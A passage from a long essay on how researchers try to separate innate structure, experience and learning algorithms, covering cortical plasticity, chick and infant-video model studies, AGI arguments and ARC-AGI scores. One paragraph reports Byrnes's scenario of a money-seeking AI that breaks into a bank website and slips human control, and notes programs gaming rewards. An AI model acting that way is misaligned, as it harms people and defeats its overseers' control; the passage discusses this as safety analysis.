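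Each whisker has its own patch in a mouse's cortex, although neurons in neighbouring patches respond to it too. In one study, after a stroke destroyed the patch for one whisker, the number of neurons that responded to that whisker did not increase, although researchers had expected nearby neurons to switch to it. The neurons that already responded to it did so more strongly, but only if the researchers plucked out the other whiskers and so forced the mouse to rely on the remaining one.

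Makin and Krakauer give a similar explanation of an experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first months. Most neurons in the kitten's visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Most of those neurons normally receive signals from both eyes, so the input from the open eye was not new, although textbooks describe that eye as taking over the closed eye's territory.

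They apply the same argument to children who lose the use of language areas on the left side of the brain around birth. In some of these children, the matching areas on the right process language instead. The right side already plays some part in language in most people, so these areas may be doing more of what they already did.

The ferrets are harder to explain this way, because surgery gave their auditory cortex an input it never normally receives. Makin and Krakauer accept that the neurons developed new visual responses. They object that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which any sensory area might manage with its existing circuits. But the ferrets could also distinguish stripes of different widths, which requires more than detecting a light. This does not show that they used the new map of line angles, so the third requirement is only partly met.

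The most disputed evidence comes from people born blind. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over it doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer point out that these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex had simply taken over touch. The pulses can also affect distant areas, and much of the activity occurs in higher visual areas that may process touch or sound in sighted people too.

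Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Marina Bedny defended the opposite view in 2024. They argue that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to features such as the grammar of sentences, which have little to do with its function in sighted people. They agree that existing connections limit what an area can become, but think the same connections can support quite different functions depending on experience.

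Tian and colleagues found some support for this view by comparing 475 newborns with blind and sighted adults. They used brain scans to see which other areas were active in step with the visual cortex. In the higher visual areas, the newborns resembled blind adults more than sighted ones, with stronger links to the prefrontal cortex than to areas for hearing and touch. Vision may therefore change connections that everyone has at birth, and blind people may keep more of the original pattern. But finding that two areas are active together does not show what either one computes.

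The evidence from adults with injuries favours Makin and Krakauer more clearly. Earlier work had seemed to show dramatic changes in the cortex. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes monkeys that had lost sensation in an arm, in which responses to the face spread across 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex that had previously responded to the arm. In 2014 Niranjan Kambi and colleagues found that a similar spread in monkeys with spinal injuries disappeared when they silenced part of the brainstem, so the change had begun outside the cortex.

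In 2025 Hunter Schone, Tamar Makin and colleagues reported on three people they had scanned before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The brain's map of the missing hand remained largely the same, and the area for the lips did not expand into it. The sample is tiny, but it allowed each person's map to be compared before and after the loss, whereas earlier studies had usually compared amputees with other people.

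Some cortical changes seem to follow training. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports on patients whose surgeons had moved a muscle's tendon from the elbow to the hand. As the patients learned to grip with the muscle, the cortical area that controlled it appeared to move towards the hand area. The study included few patients, and the hand area may already have had weak connections to the muscle.

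The dispute matters less to the question of how the cortex learns than it first seems. Makin and Krakauer do not deny that experience changes the cortex, since strengthening existing connections is one of the main ways brains are thought to learn. Byrnes's hypothesis also does not require an adult's visual cortex to be able to learn language after an injury. The hypothesis would be weakened if the responses that experience strengthens were already useful at birth, but studies of injured adults cannot show whether they were, because those adults had already spent years learning.

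The dispute matters more for the claim that the cortex is uniform. Makin and Krakauer, like Marcus et al. (2014), doubt that evidence from sensory areas applies to the prefrontal cortex.

### Why several algorithms remain possible

Even when researchers control everything a brain experiences, different algorithms can still lead to the same result, as in the earlier toy example.

In the syllable experiments, matching the frequency of the pairs made it unlikely that babies relied on simple counting. But a baby could have tracked how well each syllable predicts the next one or the one before, because both probabilities drop at word boundaries. A baby could also have found the words without calculating probabilities, since computer programs that store short fragments, strengthen those that recur and forget the rest can find the words in similar streams. To tell these explanations apart, researchers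 need streams for which each explanation predicts a different result.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a computer version of the face-deprivation experiment in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They removed every picture with a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The trained network still developed units that preferred faces, although they were less specific to faces than usual. It also showed no significant loss in its ability to categorise faces and tell them apart.

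The deprived monkeys did not develop stable face patches, so AlexNet trained in this way does not reproduce what happened in their brains. This mismatch does not show which part of the model is wrong. The monkey's learning rule may differ from AlexNet's, but AlexNet also learned from labelled photographs, had no body and did not choose where to look. The two measures may not be equivalent either, because a face patch in an fMRI scan is a much larger structure than a few selective units in a network. The network's ability to tell faces apart without training on them resembles Sugita's behavioural result, and shows that an animal could have some skill with unfamiliar faces without innate knowledge of them.

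Researchers can rule out more candidate learning algorithms by changing one kind of experience at a time and measuring both behaviour and the brain at several ages. An algorithm that reproduced the missing face patches, the normal hand patches, the trained symbol patches and where the monkeys looked would have passed a much harder test than one that matched any single result. It could still fail to predict what happens when researchers change the animals' experience in a new way.

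## Testing candidate learning algorithms on the experience of infants and chicks

The most direct way to test a candidate learning algorithm is to give it the experience a young animal had and compare what each can then do. If both receive the same input and take the same test, any difference in their results should come from the learner. Researchers can only approximate these conditions. The AlexNet experiment without faces came close, but the network learned from labelled photographs that no monkey had seen.

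### The choices at each step

Researchers start by recording or simulating what the young animal sensed. A head camera records real experience, but usually only a small part of it, and the camera turns with the head. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which uses head-camera recordings from the homes of 100 infants, cites evidence that 80% of young children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture, so the images contain most of what an infant looked at, along with much that it ignored. A simulation can cover everything an animal might see, but only if the animal's surroundings are simple enough to reconstruct.

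Next, researchers choose the network's starting state. Most use random weights, although retinal waves shape an animal's visual system before it can see. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores one way to include this stage, by first training networks on simulated prenatal input. Researchers also need to test the network before any training, because its design alone may solve part of the task.

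The network then needs a training signal. Nobody tells a chick what it is looking at, so researchers mostly use *self-supervised learning*, in which the signal comes from the data. For example, the network may have to predict a hidden part of an image. Researchers also decide how many times to show the network each image.

Finally, researchers give the chick and the network the same test. A chick can show that it recognises an object by walking towards it, but a network produces only numbers, so researchers need a rule for turning these into a choice. Passing the test may also require less ability than its designers think. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) uses a vision model to examine whether recognising an object that has turned while out of sight requires mental rotation.

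If an algorithm matches the animal's performance, it can produce the ability from the starting state and experience it was given, but the brain may use a different algorithm that works equally well. A failure is harder to interpret, because the recording may lack something the animal sensed, or the algorithm may lack a body or the innate drives that direct an animal's attention. A failure counts most clearly against an algorithm when another one succeeds with the same input.

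### Chicks that have seen one object

The psychologist Justin Wood raised 35 chicks from hatching in automated chambers. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen, and imprinted on it. In the second week, the chamber regularly showed this object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another, and tracked which one the chick stayed near. The chicks recognised their object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even when the change of view altered the image more than a change of object would have.

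Wood concluded at the time that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether a network could learn to do this from what the chicks saw. The team, which included Wood, recreated the chambers in a video game engine. A virtual agent moved between random points and recorded 10,000 images in each of Wood's four rearing conditions. The researchers then used five self-supervised algorithms to train convolutional networks on the images from one condition at a time.

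To test a network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the network's output. The classifier learned from 11 ranges of viewpoints and then had to identify the objects in the twelfth. The five algorithms scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where chance was 50%.

Testing the networks before training showed how much their design contributed:

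| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest network did well before training, because a convolutional design suits images and the classifier could use what the random weights produced. A researcher who tested it only after training would have credited the learning algorithm with a score that the network had mostly reached beforehand. The smallest network began close to chance, so its result after training is better evidence that the chicks' surroundings contained enough information to learn from.

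Transformers have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained them on 80,000 images from the same virtual chambers. The main version learned by treating images less than a third of a second apart as views of the same thing. It matched or beat the chicks at every model size, although the smallest model did worse than the larger ones. A convolutional network with the same training objective did 7.3% better than the transformer.

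The researchers estimate that a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week, assuming it sees ten a second and sleeps half the time. The networks needed far fewer images, but they went through them 100 times, so a network trained on 80,000 images processed 8 million. Whether it learned more efficiently than a chick depends on whether repeated images are counted.

Pandey and colleagues now reject Wood's original conclusion. They argue that newborn chicks have a general ability to learn from how images change over time, which would be enough to explain the results. Their simulations show that the task doesn't require built-in object recognition, but they don't show that chicks lack it.

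### A test that many learners can pass

The chick task does little to identify the learning algorithm, because many different algorithms pass it. One of the successful networks did not use backpropagation, the standard method of sending error signals back through every layer, which many researchers think brains cannot do. Networks trained on video from cameras worn by adults in daily life recognised the objects about as well as networks trained in the virtual chambers, so the type of experience also made little difference.

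The pattern of errors is more informative. Across the 12 ranges of viewpoints, nearly all the networks that learned from successive images did well and badly on the same views as the chicks. Their scores correlated with the chicks' average about as well as an individual chick's did. However, networks with quite different designs all showed this pattern, and 12 ranges is a small number for such a comparison.

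The networks also had help that the chicks did not. The classifier received labelled images of both objects from many angles, whereas a chick had seen only its own object from one range of angles. When the researchers trained the classifier on a single range, the networks did worse but still beat chance. In another version without labels, most of the networks reconstructed images of the familiar object more accurately than images of the unfamiliar one, but that comparison used thousands of images, so even a small difference would have been statistically significant. The programmers also made the virtual agent keep its gaze on the object as it moved, whereas a chick has to be motivated to look.

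Artificial agents that have to act for themselves do less well. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Wood's group raised agents in virtual chambers and rewarded them for exploring. The agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, much as chicks imprint, but mostly recognised it only from familiar angles, whereas nearly all the chicks recognised their object from new angles. The agents may have done worse because of how they processed images, how they were rewarded or how they moved, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

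Conditions in which chicks fail provide stricter tests. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks also form distorted impressions of objects that move too fast. A network that learned easily from line drawings or fast-moving objects would be a poor model of a chick, even if it did well on the original task.

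Object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight, is harder to explain by learning. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports two experiments with eight chicks each. One group had never seen an object go behind another, but searched for hidden objects in the right place. The other had seen objects disappear behind one screen and reappear from behind another thousands of times, but searched as if this had never happened. An algorithm that simply adapts to what it sees should have learned to expect objects to move between screens in this way. Either the chicks had the expectation of object permanence before they hatched, or their learning system strongly favours it. Pandey and colleagues cite other experiments in which object permanence developed only in chicks that had seen objects move slowly and smoothly,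 so some experience may still be necessary.

### Learning words from one child's video

Researchers cannot raise children in chambers, so they rely on head cameras to study human learning. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one child aged 6 to 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking time and provided 600,000 images and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

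The model has one network for images and one for language. Training adjusts them so that an utterance and an image from the same moment produce similar outputs, while mismatched pairs produce different ones. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the model gradually links the two. In the test, the model received a word and selected the matching image from four, all from the child's videos. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 concepts, compared with 25% by chance.

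When the researchers shuffled which utterances went with which images before training, the model's accuracy fell to 26.7%, so it had learned from words and objects occurring together. When they left the image network's weights random, it scored 38.0%, so learning about images also mattered. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test and did relatively poorly on ambiguous words such as "floor" and "hand".

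On clean photographs of single objects from 64 categories, the child-trained model scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Much of what the model had learned therefore did not generalize beyond the places and objects in the child's videos. Children can apply new words more widely, although nobody gave this child the same test.

The model also had an advantage over a baby because it received written words, while a baby has to find the words in continuous speech, as in the experiment with "bidaku". The result is good evidence that some common nouns can be learned from associations alone, but the model's task left out part of the problem that children solve.

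### More children and more video

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children, including the original child, and used software to transcribe the speech. On 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%, where chance was again 25%. The child whose model scored lowest had often heard its parents talk to each other about things out of view.

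Training on about three and a half times as much video from the original child raised accuracy on the original 22 concepts only a little, to 63.2%. A model trained on entirely different videos of the same child scored 57.1%, so memorising particular frames does not explain the results, although the videos showed the same home and many of the same objects.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *EgoBabyVLM*, where they trained two kinds of model on BabyView, 863 hours of video from young children. The models performed near chance on new tests of nouns, adjectives and grammar. The same kinds of model did much better when trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

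They attribute the difference to how closely words match pictures. Adults rarely describe exactly what a child is looking at. To measure the match, they compared utterances with their accompanying images and with randomly chosen ones. A score of 0 means the true pairs fit no better than random pairs, and the highest possible score is 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and BabyView 0.012.

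The two studies are compatible because Vong and Lake tested common nouns with images from the child's own surroundings, while the newer tests used rarer words, whole sentences and unfamiliar pictures. Changing the input clearly improved the models in the BabyView study. But children learn language from input much like BabyView's, so they must have something the models lack. It could be a better learning algorithm, the motivation to work out what people mean, or information the camera misses, such as where an adult is pointing.

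Training on vision without language has worked better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView. It learned to predict the rest of a video frame from a tenth of that frame and a full frame from less than half a second earlier. The earlier frame showed what things looked like, so the fragments of the later one were useful mainly for working out how those things had moved.

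The researchers then tested the trained network by making small changes to its input. To find the edges of a cup, for instance, they shifted a small patch of the cup and checked which other parts of the picture the network predicted would move too. With this method, the network separated objects from their backgrounds almost as well as specialised systems trained on labelled data. It was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away, and nearly perfect on most tests of what happens when a hand moves or releases objects. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most of these tasks.

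Another recent self-supervised algorithm, V-JEPA2, did well on the hand tests after training on a large video collection, but not after training on BabyView. Aw and colleagues' network succeeded with BabyView, so the video evidently contained enough information. Comparing the two results is therefore more informative about the algorithms than either result alone.

The researchers acknowledge that they built in the network's design, its learning rule and the procedures for querying it, and suggest that evolution might have hardwired similar procedures. The procedure for finding objects assumes that parts that move together belong to the same object, which is close to a principle that core knowledge theorists consider innate. The network learned how things move, but the researchers specified what counts as an object. They did not test object permanence, because the network processes only two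 moments at a time and cannot retain information about something that has gone out of sight.

### Expectations about objects and people

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind tested a model with a method borrowed from infant studies. They trained the model, PLATO, to predict what would happen next in computer-generated videos of moving objects. They then showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured its "surprise" by how wrong its predictions were. Each impossible video broke one of five rules, such as that solid objects do not pass through each other.

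PLATO's predictions were less accurate for the impossible videos on all five rules, even after training on only 28 hours of video. Similar models that did not represent objects separately performed much worse. However, the researchers had given PLATO outlines of every object in every frame. Its success shows that a learner that is given the objects' locations can quickly learn how they behave. Core knowledge theorists would predict roughly this result, and it does not explain how infants pick out objects in the first place.

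Later work suggests that a model does not need the outlines. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues trained models on ordinary video to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts rather than every pixel. The models could tell possible from impossible events, and did better than chance even after training on only a week of video. Beating chance is a low standard, though, and a large prediction error in a model is not the same as a baby's longer look, which can have other causes.

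Models have been less successful at learning about people's goals. Gala Stojnić and colleagues compared 11-month-olds with neural networks in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), using animations of simple shapes that moved around a grid. In one task, a shape repeatedly went to one of two objects before the objects changed places. The infants expected the shape to go to the same object rather than the same location. They also expected it to take an efficient route. The networks did not reproduce these expectations, although they had trained on many similar animations.

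Newer models have narrowed the gap. Alice Hein and Klaus Diepold reported in *Comparing intuitions about agents' goals, preferences and actions in human infants and video transformers* (2023) that a video transformer came closer to the infants' responses, but relied partly on quirks of the training animations. In 2024, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues set new records on three of the five tasks with a model that represents the objects in a scene and the relations between them (*Neural reasoning about agents' goals, preferences, and actions*). Higher scores on these tasks are only weak evidence of infant-like learning, because the models are trained on the animations beforehand, while the infants have had no such training but have spent 11 months with people and have reached for things themselves.

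A match at a single age also reveals little about how either learner developed. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) found that transformers were more accurate than three- to six-year-olds on tests of geometry, and that similar kinds of concept were easy or hard for both. Testing the models repeatedly during training could show whether they acquire the concepts in the same order as children, which is still unknown.

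### Do babies pretrain?

Head-camera models learn from a recording without acting. The dispute mentioned earlier is about whether babies do something similar at first. It began with *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024). A *foundation model*, such as the one underlying ChatGPT, is a large network that engineers first train on broad data, a stage called pretraining, and later adapt to particular tasks.

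Cusack and colleagues compared the timing of brain development across species and found that human brains are not especially immature at birth. This contradicts biologists' frequent explanation that babies are helpless because they are born early, with unusually immature brains. Horses and chickens can walk on the day they are born, whereas human babies go through a long period of helplessness that puts them at risk (Trinity College Dublin, *Babies use ‘helpless’ infant period to learn powerful foundation models*, 2024). Cusack and colleagues propose that what babies learn during this period compensates for the risk by making later skills easier to acquire.

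Zettersten and colleagues agree that babies learn from patterns in what they see and hear, but reject the idea that babies go through a first stage in which they do not act on what they have learned. They point out that babies of two to five months make sounds to get adults to respond, and that these responses help the babies learn to speak. They also argue that newborns are less helpless than they seem, because turning towards a nipple and seeking eye contact bring them food and care. They list imitation as another early learning behaviour, but this is weaker support because there are doubts about whether newborns imitate.

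They also derive a prediction from the pretraining theory. If a long period without action helps babies learn, those who walk early should be at a disadvantage later. However, early walkers tend to talk earlier. This counts against the theory but is not decisive, because a child whose brain matures quickly might both walk and talk early. Cusack and colleagues could also reply that the important period ends long before walking begins.

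Zettersten and colleagues suggest that the long period of immaturity instead gives children time to learn from other people. In Neuroscience News' *Why Human Babies Evolved to Be So Dependent*, the psychologist Stuart Hammond similarly describes humans as a species that evolved to depend on each other.

The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the brain. If the cortex has little control over movement in the first months, it could be learning much as Cusack and colleagues propose while the brainstem turns the baby's head and moves its limbs. The baby's own actions would then help select the data the cortex learns from, even if the cortex did not choose those actions. Visual categories have been found in the cortex at two months, long before babies act on them, which fits this explanation.

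A camera on a child's head records what the child turned towards, picked up and brought close to its face. A network trained on the recording benefits from these choices without having to make them, so its success does not show that a passive learner could have gathered equally useful data.

Acting may also teach something that a recording cannot. In *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this with pairs of kittens. One kitten walked around a drum and pulled the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight, for instance by stretching out a paw as a surface approached. The passengers did not, but they caught up within days once they could move freely.

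Researchers could run a similar experiment with artificial agents by letting one explore a virtual home and training a second on a recording of everything the first one saw. If the second agent learned just as much, acting would matter mainly because it produces better data. If it learned less, a camera recording would not capture everything a baby learns from.

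## What the separation means for building general AI

Researchers who want to base AI on the brain disagree about which part to copy. Byrnes would copy the learning algorithm, which he expects to be far simpler than what an adult has learned with it, and add a few innate drives such as curiosity. Cognitive scientists such as Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gary Marcus, who draw on Elizabeth Spelke's work on core knowledge, would also build in some of what infants understand very early. Marblestone would start with training signals. He argues in an Asterisk essay that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but know much less about which signals should drive learning.

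A single machine could include all of these, so the disagreement is mostly about what current machines lack.

### The argument from a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered. Some people start companies that earn a billion dollars a year, and most could learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, all without anyone redesigning their brains. The same brain design produced farming, computers and rockets. These have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah, so he argues that evolution can't have built in a separate ability for each. He adds that the instructions for the brain have to fit in a small genome, and that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees.

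Byrnes concludes that most of human intelligence comes from a compact learning procedure in the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers in each unit do, but the theories contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes reasons that if one of the theories were correct and complete, a simulation based on it could learn to see, talk and do science. He therefore takes the brain as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists and that researchers haven't found it.

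Byrnes expects the discovery to have drastic consequences. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine as broadly capable as a person, from scratch. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. The simplicity of the algorithm alone doesn't establish either number, since a simple algorithm can need enormous computing power. The guess about the graphics card depends on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

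### Would a simple algorithm be easy to find?

A short program can be very hard to find, because every extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. A 1,000-bit program is roughly as long as one sentence of text, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, strings of that length. Nobody could search them by trial and error, so researchers need good hints about where to look.

Byrnes accepts that simple ideas can take a long time to discover. He answers the objection that AI companies would already have found a better algorithm if one existed by comparing the search to the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have tried to prove since 1859 and whose proof might still be elegant. He concedes that very profitable inventions rarely stay undiscovered for long, but gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. This reasonably defends the claim that the algorithm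 exists, but it also means we can infer little from the algorithm's simplicity about when anyone will find it.

The size of the genome sets only an upper limit on the complexity of an innate learning algorithm. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, enough for more than a thousand novels. An algorithm that took up just 1% of that space would be as long as a dozen novels, and few programmers would call it simple. The small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees suggests that the last step to human intelligence needed little new information, but the machinery both species share had hundreds of millions of years to become complicated.

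In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador imagine writing a program that a single cell could run to build itself into a brain. The program has to fit in about 1 gigabyte, finish within about a year, and work for a worm's 302 neurons as well as a human's billions. These limits rule out the obvious strategies, because the genome can't store every connection and nerve fibres would take too long to find their targets by searching blindly. The remaining strategies resemble what developing animals do, so Kerstjens and Zador hope that researchers can work out the brain's design from what a genome could specify. If similar reasoning narrowed down the possible learning rules, Byrnes's search would be easier. But Kerstjens and Zador are asking how a brain gets its wiring, and the same compact program might also wire in useful knowledge.

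Even the right algorithm might achieve little without a rich upbringing. Anatomically modern people lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and Byrnes's examples (farming, computers and rockets) all come from roughly the last 12,000 years. Over that period, what each generation could learn from the previous one changed far more than the brain did. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain but lacked knowledge that local communities had built up over generations.

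Byrnes could reply that a machine would not have to repeat this history, because it could read what people have already written. That is a good reason to think such a machine is possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how quickly engineers could recognise the right algorithm. If a candidate learned poorly, they would have to work out whether the fault lay in the algorithm, its training signals or its experience. The models trained on head-camera video from young children raise the same problem. Slow training would make the problem worse, since if each test took a month, a team that ran ten at a time would finish only 120 a year. Byrnes expects scaling up, debugging and training to add a couple of years at most, though he says nobody can be sure.

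### Which drives would a machine need?

Byrnes uses "innate drive" to mean anything the hardwired part of the brain makes rewarding or unpleasant in itself. He thinks a machine would need an innate drive for curiosity, at least at first. For example, early learning programs did badly at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so programs that learned only from points almost never got a reward. Programs did much better once researchers also rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. An experienced machine might no longer need the drive, because it would have learned that exploring is useful.

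Undirected curiosity could also be useless, since a machine might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore suggests a second drive, to pay attention to people and language, similar to whatever makes newborns turn towards faces. He thinks it would be easy to build, because software can already tell speech from other sounds. Experiments on newborns are useful here because they can show what an infant pays attention to before it knows why those things matter, though they don't reveal the learning algorithm.

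Byrnes does not think general intelligence requires sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand other people and carry out elaborate plans without caring about anyone. Autistic people and people with schizophrenia, he adds, have general intelligence, although he thinks their social drives differ from other people's and from each other's.

These examples are convincing for sympathy and guilt, but less so for an interest in other people. Byrnes himself says that sociopaths would rather manipulate people than toys, so they still have a reason to watch others and learn from them. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on problems that involved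 learning from others or communicating. If this early advantage is what lets children absorb a culture, a machine might need more elaborate social drives than a speech detector, though a machine that can learn from text might not.

Byrnes argues that a machine without social drives would be no less intelligent, but would have no reason to treat people well for their own sake. Developers could leave these drives out without meaning harm. For example, a team that wanted a program to make money would probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. This would work until the program became capable enough to discover that it could also borrow the money or break into the bank's website. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a drive that would reliably keep such a machine under human control. He cannot test his argument on a brain-like AGI because none exists, but simpler programs have often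 found ways to collect rewards that their designers did not intend.

### The dispute over building in infant knowledge

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argue that children approach new tasks with "start-up software", including a basic understanding of objects and of other people's goals. In one of their examples, a network practised each Atari game for about 924 hours and a professional player practised for about two, yet the network did far worse at *Frostbite*, a game about building an igloo. Lake and colleagues thought people learn such games quickly partly because they already understand objects and goals, and the later experiment with a disguised video game supports this. They did not claim that all of this understanding is innate, since infants might learn some of it very early.

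Marcus argues more directly for innate structure in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind presented it as learning without human knowledge, but Marcus pointed out that its programmers had built in the rules and a method of searching through possible moves. He proposed building similar foundations into other machines, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which planned its moves by learning to predict what mattered in a game instead of using built-in rules. This supports the case for learning, but MuZero kept the built-in search method, which supports Marcus's case for innate structure.

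Others expect built-in knowledge to matter less as computers improve. Simple methods that use large amounts of data and computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton called this pattern the "bitter lesson" of AI research.

A genome is too small to hold a full set of trained weights, but engineers can train a network on video once and copy its weights into every later machine. Each copy would then start with some knowledge of objects, whether or not babies do. Engineers therefore need to know whether a general-purpose learner can acquire this knowledge at all. Recent video models suggest that it can learn a lot about how objects move, although these models still depend on important choices by their designers. The evidence that general-purpose learners can learn to understand what people want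 is weaker. If they kept failing at that, engineers would have a strong reason to find out what infants start with.

### The case that AI doesn't need the brain's algorithm

AI researchers could reach AGI without learning how the cortex works. The transformer's design drew little on neuroscience. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says nervous systems aren't wired like artificial networks at all. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris adds that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. If they are right, the difficulty of isolating the brain's learning algorithm is a problem for psychology and neuroscience but need not hold back AI. Marblestone accepts that if language models are enough, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety.

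In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes states without argument that language models will never be enough, whatever developers add to them, and he expects events to settle the question soon. He thinks, for example, that they will never plan a company, found it and increase its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human help. A system could change the world well before meeting this demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Such a result leaves fewer intellectual tasks that seem to require a different algorithm, though it doesn't show that language models can run companies.

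The clearest remaining difference between people and AI is that people keep learning. Marblestone notes that current AI systems stop storing new knowledge in their weights once training ends. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a company that develops AI based on theories of the cortex, and other researchers compare language models with the brain, which learns continuously. A language model can partly make up for its fixed weights by learning in context or keeping notes. Recent tests measure, among other things, how well this works on unfamiliar tasks.

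### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills. His full definition covers many tasks and levels of skill, but the central idea for a single task is roughly:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system knew or could do before it had any experience, and *generalising* means dealing with situations unlike those it has already met. If two players reach the same level at a new game, one after an hour and the other after a thousand, the first learned more efficiently, provided that neither started with an advantage. The definition closely matches the distinction between innate behaviour, learned content and the learning algorithm. Under this definition, a system gets no credit for what its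 designers supplied or for skill that came only from a large amount of practice.

Nobody can measure all of a person's priors, so Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, that tries to rely on only a few that everyone shares. These priors, which he took from core knowledge research, are an understanding of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles use no words or facts. In the original version, a person or program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

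The test limits which priors are useful but does not equalise experience. Adults have decades of it, and AI developers can train their models on similar puzzles. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's model Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on a harder second version.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If a person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores 1%. The person in this comparison is the second-best of ten first-time players,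 and an AI that needs fewer actions than that person gets no extra credit. There is no limit on how long an AI can think before each action, but trying things at random lowers its score.

Scores rose within months:

| Model | Date | What the model could keep between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | ARC Prize's official setup | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Official setup, which discarded its reasoning | 7.8% |
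| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Its reasoning, in OpenAI's own setup | 38.3% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | ARC Prize's official setup | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
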